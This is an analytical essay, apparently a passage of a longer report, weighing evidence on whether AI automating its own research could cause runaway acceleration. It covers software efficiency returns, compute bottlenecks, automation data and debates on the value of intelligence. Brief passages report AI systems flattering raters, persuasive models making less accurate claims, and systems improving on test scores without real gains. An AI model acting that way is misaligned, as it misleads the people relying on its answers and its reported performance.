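Much of the uncertainty is about how fast software has improved. Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency go as high as tenfold. At the low end, Tadepalli cites Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Of this, 2,700-fold came from changes that pay off more as models get larger, leaving a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period that doesn't depend on size. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, r would be about 2.7 at the tenfold yearly rate and about 0.1 if only the gains that don't depend on size are counted.

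The feedback condition assumes that the number of chips stays fixed, but all of the data come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips. If the extra computing power made many of the software gains possible, past data overstate r. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also point out that most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's initial training, which would understate r. An r of about 1 seems a fair summary of the evidence, but it doesn't show which side of the threshold we are on.

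### How quickly the pace could rise

Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months. They average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before it.

That speed depends on λ − β, which can differ greatly between fields with the same r. A λ of 1.4 is higher than most estimates for other fields, and means that researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.36 and the pace would take nearly four years to rise tenfold. The software would have to improve about 15-million-fold to reach that pace, rather than about 370-fold, and it might well reach physical limits first.

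On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump at the moment of automation, which could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that AI systems use about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of human research work. That gives the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and it sets aside no computing power for experiments.

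### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which uses a lot of computing power. If thinking can't replace these experiments, a fixed stock of chips will eventually limit progress, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the prospects for an explosion depend heavily on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. In Jones's model of research tasks, the number θ describes how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest. If θ is above zero when the model is applied to thinking and computing power, enough thinking can make up for the shortage, and r > 1 remains the right condition. If θ is below zero, the fixed stock of chips caps effective research effort. Progress can then speed up indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that each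 improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

One attempt to measure θ, which describes how easily computing can substitute for researchers, used the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between the two from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have shifted heavily towards computing, and they did. The resulting estimate of θ is about 0.6.

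But the leading models also grew, so an experiment close to their size needed more and more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments of that size rather than raw computing power, the price of an experiment rises faster than pay, and the result reverses. On this measure, thinking can't replace experiments at all, and θ is effectively minus infinity.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate suggesting that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%.

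Even if θ is below zero, the ceiling might be high. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with θ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Giving thinking and computing power equal weight reproduces this figure, and yields ceilings of 4 times at θ = −0.5 and 2 times at −1. In the comments, Davidson accepts an argument against the lower values. The ratio of researchers to computing power has varied by orders of magnitude, and if the two were such poor substitutes, one of them should already have become a hard bottleneck. He finds this argument less persuasive if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments.

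Forethought also replies that better algorithms make experiments need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu object that the same algorithms also make the leading models more powerful, so an experiment at the new frontier still takes the same share of a company's chips.

The main question is whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in large models. If they can learn enough from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. They can already make some of these predictions, but some ideas only help at large scale. AI systems that got better at making them would ease the computing bottleneck, but nobody has measured how much better they could get.

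### When people still do some of the work

The condition r > 1 also assumes that AI does all of the research. Tadepalli analyzes the case where people always do some of it, although their share keeps shrinking. Efficiency and capability must then both improve fast enough. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on the tasks AI has taken over, and capability is the share of tasks that AI can do.

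Improvements in AI efficiency and capability can't make up for each other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the speed of research. With the bottleneck strength that Tadepalli uses, research could go at most about 6 times as fast when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times as fast when it can do 90%, however efficient AI becomes. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

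This gives two conditions:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort > 1

capability return = rate at which the human share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) > 1

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task can replace work on another, and equals 1/(1 − θ). Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. The efficiency return is r from the earlier estimates, with a central value of 1.07.

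To measure capability, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task that an AI system can complete half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software, and estimates from METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These estimates give a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold, though the range is 0.6 to 8.2.

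When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. The conditions never held together in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, but they did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than any other measurement.

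### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough, without waiting for full automation. They measure AI systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

return to research × gain in research productivity per index point × index points gained as software improves

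AI progress speeds up without outside help if the product of three factors exceeds 1. One is how much software efficiency grows with research effort, which is estimated at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. Another is how much efficiency raises the capability index. This is about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The last is how much more productive each point makes research. The product exceeds 1 if that gain is at least 15%, and it is estimated to have been about 9% since coding agents arrived.

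Tripling efficiency currently makes research slightly less than twice as productive, but the next tripling takes about three times as much research effort to achieve in the same time. More chips and more people have to make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of efficiency on research productivity is getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold where efficiency gains alone could sustain the pace.

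This verdict is fragile, as they acknowledge. If the return to research were 1.9, like Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8% and today's feedback would already exceed it. If it were 0.8, as in chess, the threshold would be about 19%. The 9% is also doubtful, because it comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but it isn't clear that people have become better at judging their effect.

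The feedback could also be strong for a while and then fade. If AI speeds up only one of two necessary parts of training, the other part eventually takes up most of the training time. Some improvements also have low limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

### Automation and acceleration so far

AI companies publish much more about how much work AI does than about how much faster research goes as a result:

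| Measure | Change | Who reports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About 8-fold rise from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
| Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, about itself |
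| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI coders | 100-fold rise in six months | OpenAI, about itself |
| Productivity of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times higher with AI | Workers' own estimates, in a METR survey |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | No sustained doubling attributable to AI | Anthropic, about itself |
| Time for METR's task length to double | 196 days over 2019–2025, 131 days since 2023 | METR, from its own tests |

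"Leads" means Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. To calculate the share, Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

The METR figures show a real acceleration, but AI research by AI can't explain most of it. The acceleration began in 2023, and at the start of 2025 AI still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. Growing computing power and better methods from human researchers are more likely causes. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam also sees little sign of AI speeding up its own development, and reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

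A team can produce eight times as much code without doubling its progress, because the rest of the work can still hold it back. Some of the extra code may also be of little use. But Claude led only a tiny share of research until the spring of 2026, so any effect on the pace of progress may not have appeared yet.

Anthropic's figures also provide a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. If Claude's share rose from 1% to 26% in five months, the share led by people fell from 99% to 74%. Tadepalli's assumptions imply a fall to about 35% over the same period. Putting the actual rate into the capability formula gives a return of just under 1, rather than 3.45. The comparison is crude, because AI may be able to do work that Anthropic hasn't yet handed over, and five months is a short time. Still, it suggests that METR's test tasks are easier to automate than real research, and that capability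 may be a tighter limit than Tadepalli's central estimate implies.

### What better AI software would bring

In most of these estimates, A measures efficiency, so a high r would mean that a company could run more and more AI researchers on the same chips, not necessarily that any of them got better at research. Ord therefore calls the standard model a "labour explosion". Tadepalli points out that the model also implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than a leading scientist in the field. If good judgement matters more than the number of researchers, a company might gain little from extra copies of the same system but a great deal from a small improvement in the system's judgement.

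Better AI software also doesn't necessarily improve knowledge of other subjects. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI research, like mathematics, offers quick feedback, unlike research on Alzheimer's disease.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most kinds of work the data to practise on don't exist. The internet contains vast amounts of code, which is the work itself, but only descriptions of most other jobs. Simulations wouldn't fill the gap, because AI systems doing research inside a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulated patient or customer behaved like a real one. The systems they developed would keep scoring better on tests without getting much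 better at the jobs the tests are meant to represent.

Reed admits that part of this is a guess. His claim that the data don't exist seems too strong for medicine and economics, where researchers have genomes, trial results and decades of official statistics. More capable AI could learn a good deal from these and need fewer examples to learn a new task. But he is right that some knowledge has to come from outside the AI system. If r is well above 1, AI software might improve a thousandfold in a few years. An AI system could then reanalyse every published study of the minimum wage in an afternoon, but it would still have only a dozen postwar American recessions to learn from.

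## Whether the history of human research is a guide to AI reasoning

The history of human research suggests that a large increase in AI thinking would bring only modest gains. American research effort rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet economic growth didn't speed up, and economists still fail to predict most recessions.

This forecast assumes that AI will add the same kind of thinking as the extra researchers did. But research effort grew mostly because there were more researchers, not because they were more capable. They also worked under constraints, such as long training and competition for jobs, that may not apply to AI. Progress may also have slowed because of how people organise research, rather than because the remaining problems are harder.

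### What ability adds

A profession that grows 20-fold has to recruit more widely, so today's average researcher is probably not much more talented than the average researcher of 1930, even though universities now admit many people they used to exclude. We therefore can't infer from the growth of research what much more talented researchers would have achieved.

Teenagers from all over the world sit the same exam at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so their scores can be compared with their later research output. The exam has six problems worth a total of 42 points. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.3% more citations. Compounded over ten points, that is about 30% more publications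 and 50% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the best predictor of later success.

The gap was much wider for the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win it as people with a doctorate from one of the ten leading departments. This figure depends on only about nine winners among the 4,710 contestants. Also, at most four people win the medal every four years, however much mathematics gets done, so a small advantage in ability can make a big difference to who wins. The effect of ability on discoveries is probably larger than the publication counts suggest but much smaller than a factor of 50.

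These results are correlations, as the scores reflect practice and enthusiasm as well as talent. In the same study, contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Judging by the gains per point, this gap is equivalent to losing about 13 of the 42 points. An AI system's results may also depend on its surroundings, since it may need laboratories and data just as much as a young mathematician needs a good university.

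### Evidence from the evolution of the brain

Even the most talented people are within the human range, so studies like this can't tell us about much larger differences in ability. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky looks for evidence in human evolution instead. He points out that our brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. At least up to the human level, better thinking evidently didn't require exponentially more hardware.

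The brain also uses about 20% of the body's energy. If our ancestors had gained little from thinking better, any mutation that made the brain more efficient should have led to a smaller brain that did the same work using less energy. Instead, brains grew, which suggests that extra thinking kept bringing benefits that outweighed the extra energy used.

Yudkowsky adds an argument from genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers an advantage s in survival and reproduction, and the population is N, then

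chance that the mutation spreads to everyone ≈ 2s

generations it takes to spread ≈ 2 × ln(N) ÷ s

Yudkowsky concludes from the pace of human evolution that returns to better thinking did not fall steeply on the way to humans. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, or roughly 22,000 years. With a 0.03% advantage, the chance is 0.06% and the time is more than two million years. If each improvement to the brain had given a far smaller advantage than the last, evolution would almost have stopped. But *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years to evolve from *Australopithecus*, and *Homo sapiens* took only 1.8 million to evolve from *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky expects an AI system that can improve itself to gain ability much faster than people ever did.

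The economist Robin Hanson disagrees. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008 and several times since. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, not from a new design, and that people could then build on what earlier generations had learned. On this view, people, unlike chimpanzees, reached the Moon largely because they had accumulated knowledge for thousands of years, and a species can gain the ability to do this only once. Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible but replies that we may have only just crossed that threshold. People have to explain their ideas in words, whereas AI systems might copy whole skills from one another.

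Hanson also argues that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of their value lies in the specialised ones. If so, AI would become more capable through many small improvements, as industry does. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team finds one big innovation in AI software and its system quickly pulls ahead. Hanson's argument is a good objection to predictions of a sudden jump in ability, but it doesn't show that the ability would be worth little once AI had it.

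The evolutionary evidence makes it hard to believe that every gain in ability needs exponentially more computing. It's much weaker evidence about scientific progress, because evolution selects for having more children, not for understanding nature. Slightly cleverer people may have outwitted rivals or attracted mates without being much better at explaining anything, and Yudkowsky concedes that competition for mates could have inflated the reproductive rewards of intelligence.

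The evidence also stops at the level of human intelligence, and returns could start to shrink there. Noahpinion, a newsletter about economics, reports a conjecture by the AI researcher François Chollet that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. Increasing it would be like making a ball rounder, with less to gain as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. Nobody has measured how close human intelligence already is to that bound.

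### Costs that AI may avoid

Large groups of people are also bad at combining their thinking. In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played against a team of more than 50,000 people on the internet, about 5,000 of whom voted on each move. He won after four months. Yudkowsky argues that AI systems would scale better, because a human player who had analysed a position deeply couldn't copy that understanding to thousands of teammates. But the team played far better than its strongest members could have alone. Kasparov was also reading its public discussions, which Yudkowsky acknowledges weakens the example substantially.

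Yudkowsky's broader impression is that an extra decade does more for science than extra scientists do. If this is because discoveries build on one another, adding AI researchers would have similarly limited benefits. Faster AI researchers could still make each discovery sooner, unless they had to wait for experiments.

As knowledge accumulates, each generation of human researchers also has to learn more before it can add anything new. Benjamin Jones, whose model of research bottlenecks appeared earlier, called this the "burden of knowledge". Researchers respond by studying for longer, or by specialising and working in larger teams. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors began to produce major ideas about eight years later at the end of the 20th century than at the beginning.

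Starting eight years later shortens a 40-year career by a fifth, so it can explain only a 1.25-fold fall in what each researcher produces. Specialisation may reduce output much more, because somebody who knows only one enzyme can't see that a method from another field would help. AI systems should mostly avoid both problems. Developers train a model once and can then run any number of copies, each trained on a far wider range of text than any person has read. But researchers also know things that nobody has written down, such as how to keep a difficult cell culture alive.

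Crowding is another drawback of adding researchers. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), by Johan Chu and James Evans, examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In larger fields, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous, and new work rarely displaced them. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received about 9% of citations. When they published 100,000 a year, the top 1% received 17%. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who can't keep up with so many papers rely on the well-known ones. Citations measure attention rather than knowledge, and a field's classics may deserve to last. Still, the finding is consistent with the evidence that extra researchers add less and less.

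AI systems can read 100,000 papers a year, so they needn't rely on the famous ones. But they learn from the same literature and may adopt its priorities, and the shrinking range of topics in AI-assisted papers is concerning. If people continue to decide which results deserve money and further work, a large number of AI papers would make the crowding worse.

Career incentives give scientists who want citations a reason to please their audience, and that pressure probably won't disappear with AI either. AI systems don't compete for tenure, but developers train them partly on human ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

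AI seems likely to make the problem of repeated mistakes worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found that on one set of tests, two different models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of a single model would presumably be even more alike. The formula used earlier for recessions in several countries implies that a million copies whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would judge a question only about as reliably as two independent experts. On questions that nobody can check, the copies could all confidently agree on a wrong answer. The problem is smaller when they divide up a job, or when experiments and formal proofs can catch their mistakes.

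### Harder problems or worse institutions

Economists often explain falling research productivity by saying that researchers have already made the easiest discoveries. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) suggests that researchers' methods for making discoveries may have got worse instead. It cites oil as evidence that people run out of things less often than they expect, since better technology has so far kept ahead of depletion.

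The essay blames several changes for making research less effective. In the mid-20th century, much of the most important work took place in companies' laboratories, many of which have since closed. Meanwhile, the teaching staff of American universities has grown from 80,000 in the 1930s to over 1.5 million. Universities reward publications and citations, whether or not the work is useful or even true. By some estimates, scientists spend nearly half their time applying for grants. High rents also keep people out of cities like San Francisco, where researchers benefit from having others nearby.

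If grant applications take half of a scientist's time, abolishing them would double the time left for research. But economy-wide research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so other faults would have to explain the remaining 20-fold fall. The 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips is even harder to explain this way, because it happened mostly in companies that depend on sales rather than on grants and citations.

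Resistance from senior scientists can't explain the slowdown either, unless they have become more obstructive or more numerous. Works in Progress cites evidence that when eminent life scientists die unexpectedly, newcomers enter their fields and produce unusually influential work, which suggests that senior scientists do hold back new ideas. But the physicist Max Planck was already complaining about this in the first half of the 20th century, when progress was fast.

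Particle physics is a clearer example of a subject that is itself difficult. Physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Even if universities treated their staff better, collecting more data might still require a larger accelerator.

The subject matter probably explains most of the decline in mature technologies like chips and crops. Institutions are a more plausible cause in academic biology, where fashions and funding committees have more influence. But a problem that is hard for people may be easier for AI. Some of the Erdős problems that AI systems began to solve in 2026 had been open for decades, so which problems are easy depends partly on who is trying to solve them. Past difficulty is a better guide to what AI will find hard when the obstacle is missing data than when people couldn't find the right idea.

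### Amodei's compressed century

The most prominent optimistic forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI could achieve in 5–10 years what human biologists would have achieved in the next 50–100. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10–100 times as fast as a person and can direct laboratory experiments.

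His argument is about researchers' ability rather than their number. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. Examples include genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks more talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, partly because very few people make them, often repeatedly. Many could also have been made years earlier, and successful projects often started out small and poorly funded.

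These are reasonable signs that talent matters, though people who have made one discovery also find it easier to get money and staff for the next. CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks. Amodei says biologists knew about this part of the bacterial immune system from the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use for gene editing. Researchers did notice the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but they worked out that these belonged to an immune system only around 2005–2007, after comparing them with viral genomes. The step to gene editing took about five more years, so much of the delay was a wait for data.

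Amodei grants that cells and animals grow at their own speed, good data are scarce, some systems are chaotic, and laws and habits change slowly. Because some experiments have to follow others, he is very skeptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year. But he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

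Jones's bottleneck model allows at most a ninefold acceleration if AI takes over all human research tasks but equipment stays the same. Amodei's forecast of a tenfold acceleration therefore requires better instruments as well as better thinking. He includes new instruments among the discoveries he expects AI to make.

Some of his specific predictions also go beyond a compressed century, because they would need more than 100 years of progress at past rates, or breakthroughs unlike those of the recent past. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more. If the American cancer death rate kept falling at its 1991–2023 pace, it would drop by 47% in 50 years and 72% in 100. He also suggests that life expectancy could double to about 150. In the United States it rose from about 68 in 1950 to 79 in 2024, and another century at that pace would raise it to about 94.

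In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI and says it could be as little as one or two years away. He asks readers to imagine powerful AI as 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027.

However, in a footnote to the first essay, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI will keep improving AI but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect. A commenter objects that he mostly describes systems that work at the level of the best people, only faster, and gives no reason why AI would stop at that level. This is a fair criticism of the premise, but more capable systems would still have to wait for many of the same experiments.

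### Narayanan and Kapoor's ceilings

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much less from ability alone. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. In a July conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said more generally that a surprising number of tasks, like predicting the weather, have inherent limits that people have nearly reached.

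For most other tasks, he thinks learning and tools limit people more than biology does. Someone from the ancient world would consider us superintelligent, although our brains are no better than theirs. If AI is another such tool, it will make people more capable, so an AI system will have to beat experts who also use AI.

The near-tie between AI systems and professional forecasters in 2026 fits Narayanan's prediction so far, but it would also occur if AI were passing through the human level as it improved. Narayanan doesn't list the tasks that are near their limits or measure how much performance on them can still improve. Even in weather forecasting, his own example, it may be possible to forecast several days further ahead.

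Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that producing more research means understanding more. *Could AI slow science?* (2025) compares AI to extra lanes on a motorway where a toll booth is causing the delay. If scientists already struggle to absorb new findings, producing papers faster won't help. An AI system could also have learned from old records to predict the planets' movements very accurately without anyone discovering gravity. In his speech, Narayanan said that human understanding is central to the purpose of science, and he expects new jobs and tools for extracting it from AI's solutions.

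This is a strong objection to counting papers, but a weaker one to AI-designed medicines. Patients can benefit from a drug that nobody fully understands, as they did for decades with aspirin. Without a good explanation, though, researchers would find it harder to discover the next drug.

Amodei and Narayanan both accept that bottlenecks outside the computer matter, and disagree mainly about how long they will last. Narayanan cites clinical trials that take 10–15 years, and expects organisations to need decades to adapt to AI, much as factories took 40 years to reorganise around electricity. Amodei thinks an excellent drug could get through the whole process in about a year, and cites the Covid-19 vaccines, which regulators authorised within nine months. But those trials finished quickly partly because infections were so common that enough volunteers fell ill within months. A trial of a drug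 to prevent Alzheimer's disease would take years even if the drug worked perfectly, unless researchers first found a reliable early marker. Amodei's timetable is therefore plausible for acute diseases, though Narayanan seems closer to the truth for slow ones.

### Whether people would use better answers

Even a correct answer achieves little until people act on it. American cities took half a century to act on what Snow had learned about cholera, and most people with high blood pressure still don't have it under control. People could be just as slow to act on better reasoning from AI.

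Experts may undervalue good advice from AI. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists received predictions from an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. Their diagnoses did not improve on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement.

Conversation may work better than a prediction alone. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello and colleagues, reports an experiment in which a language model talked with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory they each believed and responded to the evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. Many psychologists had thought evidence could not change such people's minds. In *AI Can Help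 Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had AI draft statements for British groups who disagreed about politics. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided.

The same skill can spread false beliefs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so how convincing an AI system sounds is a poor reason to trust it.

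A public record of correct predictions would be a better reason to trust AI reasoning, and forecasting tournaments are beginning to provide one. People can also check a proof in Lean or test a drug in a trial without trusting the system that proposed it. Trust will be hardest to earn on questions like whether to raise the minimum wage to an untried level, because the outcome may take years to appear and people can still disagree about what caused it.
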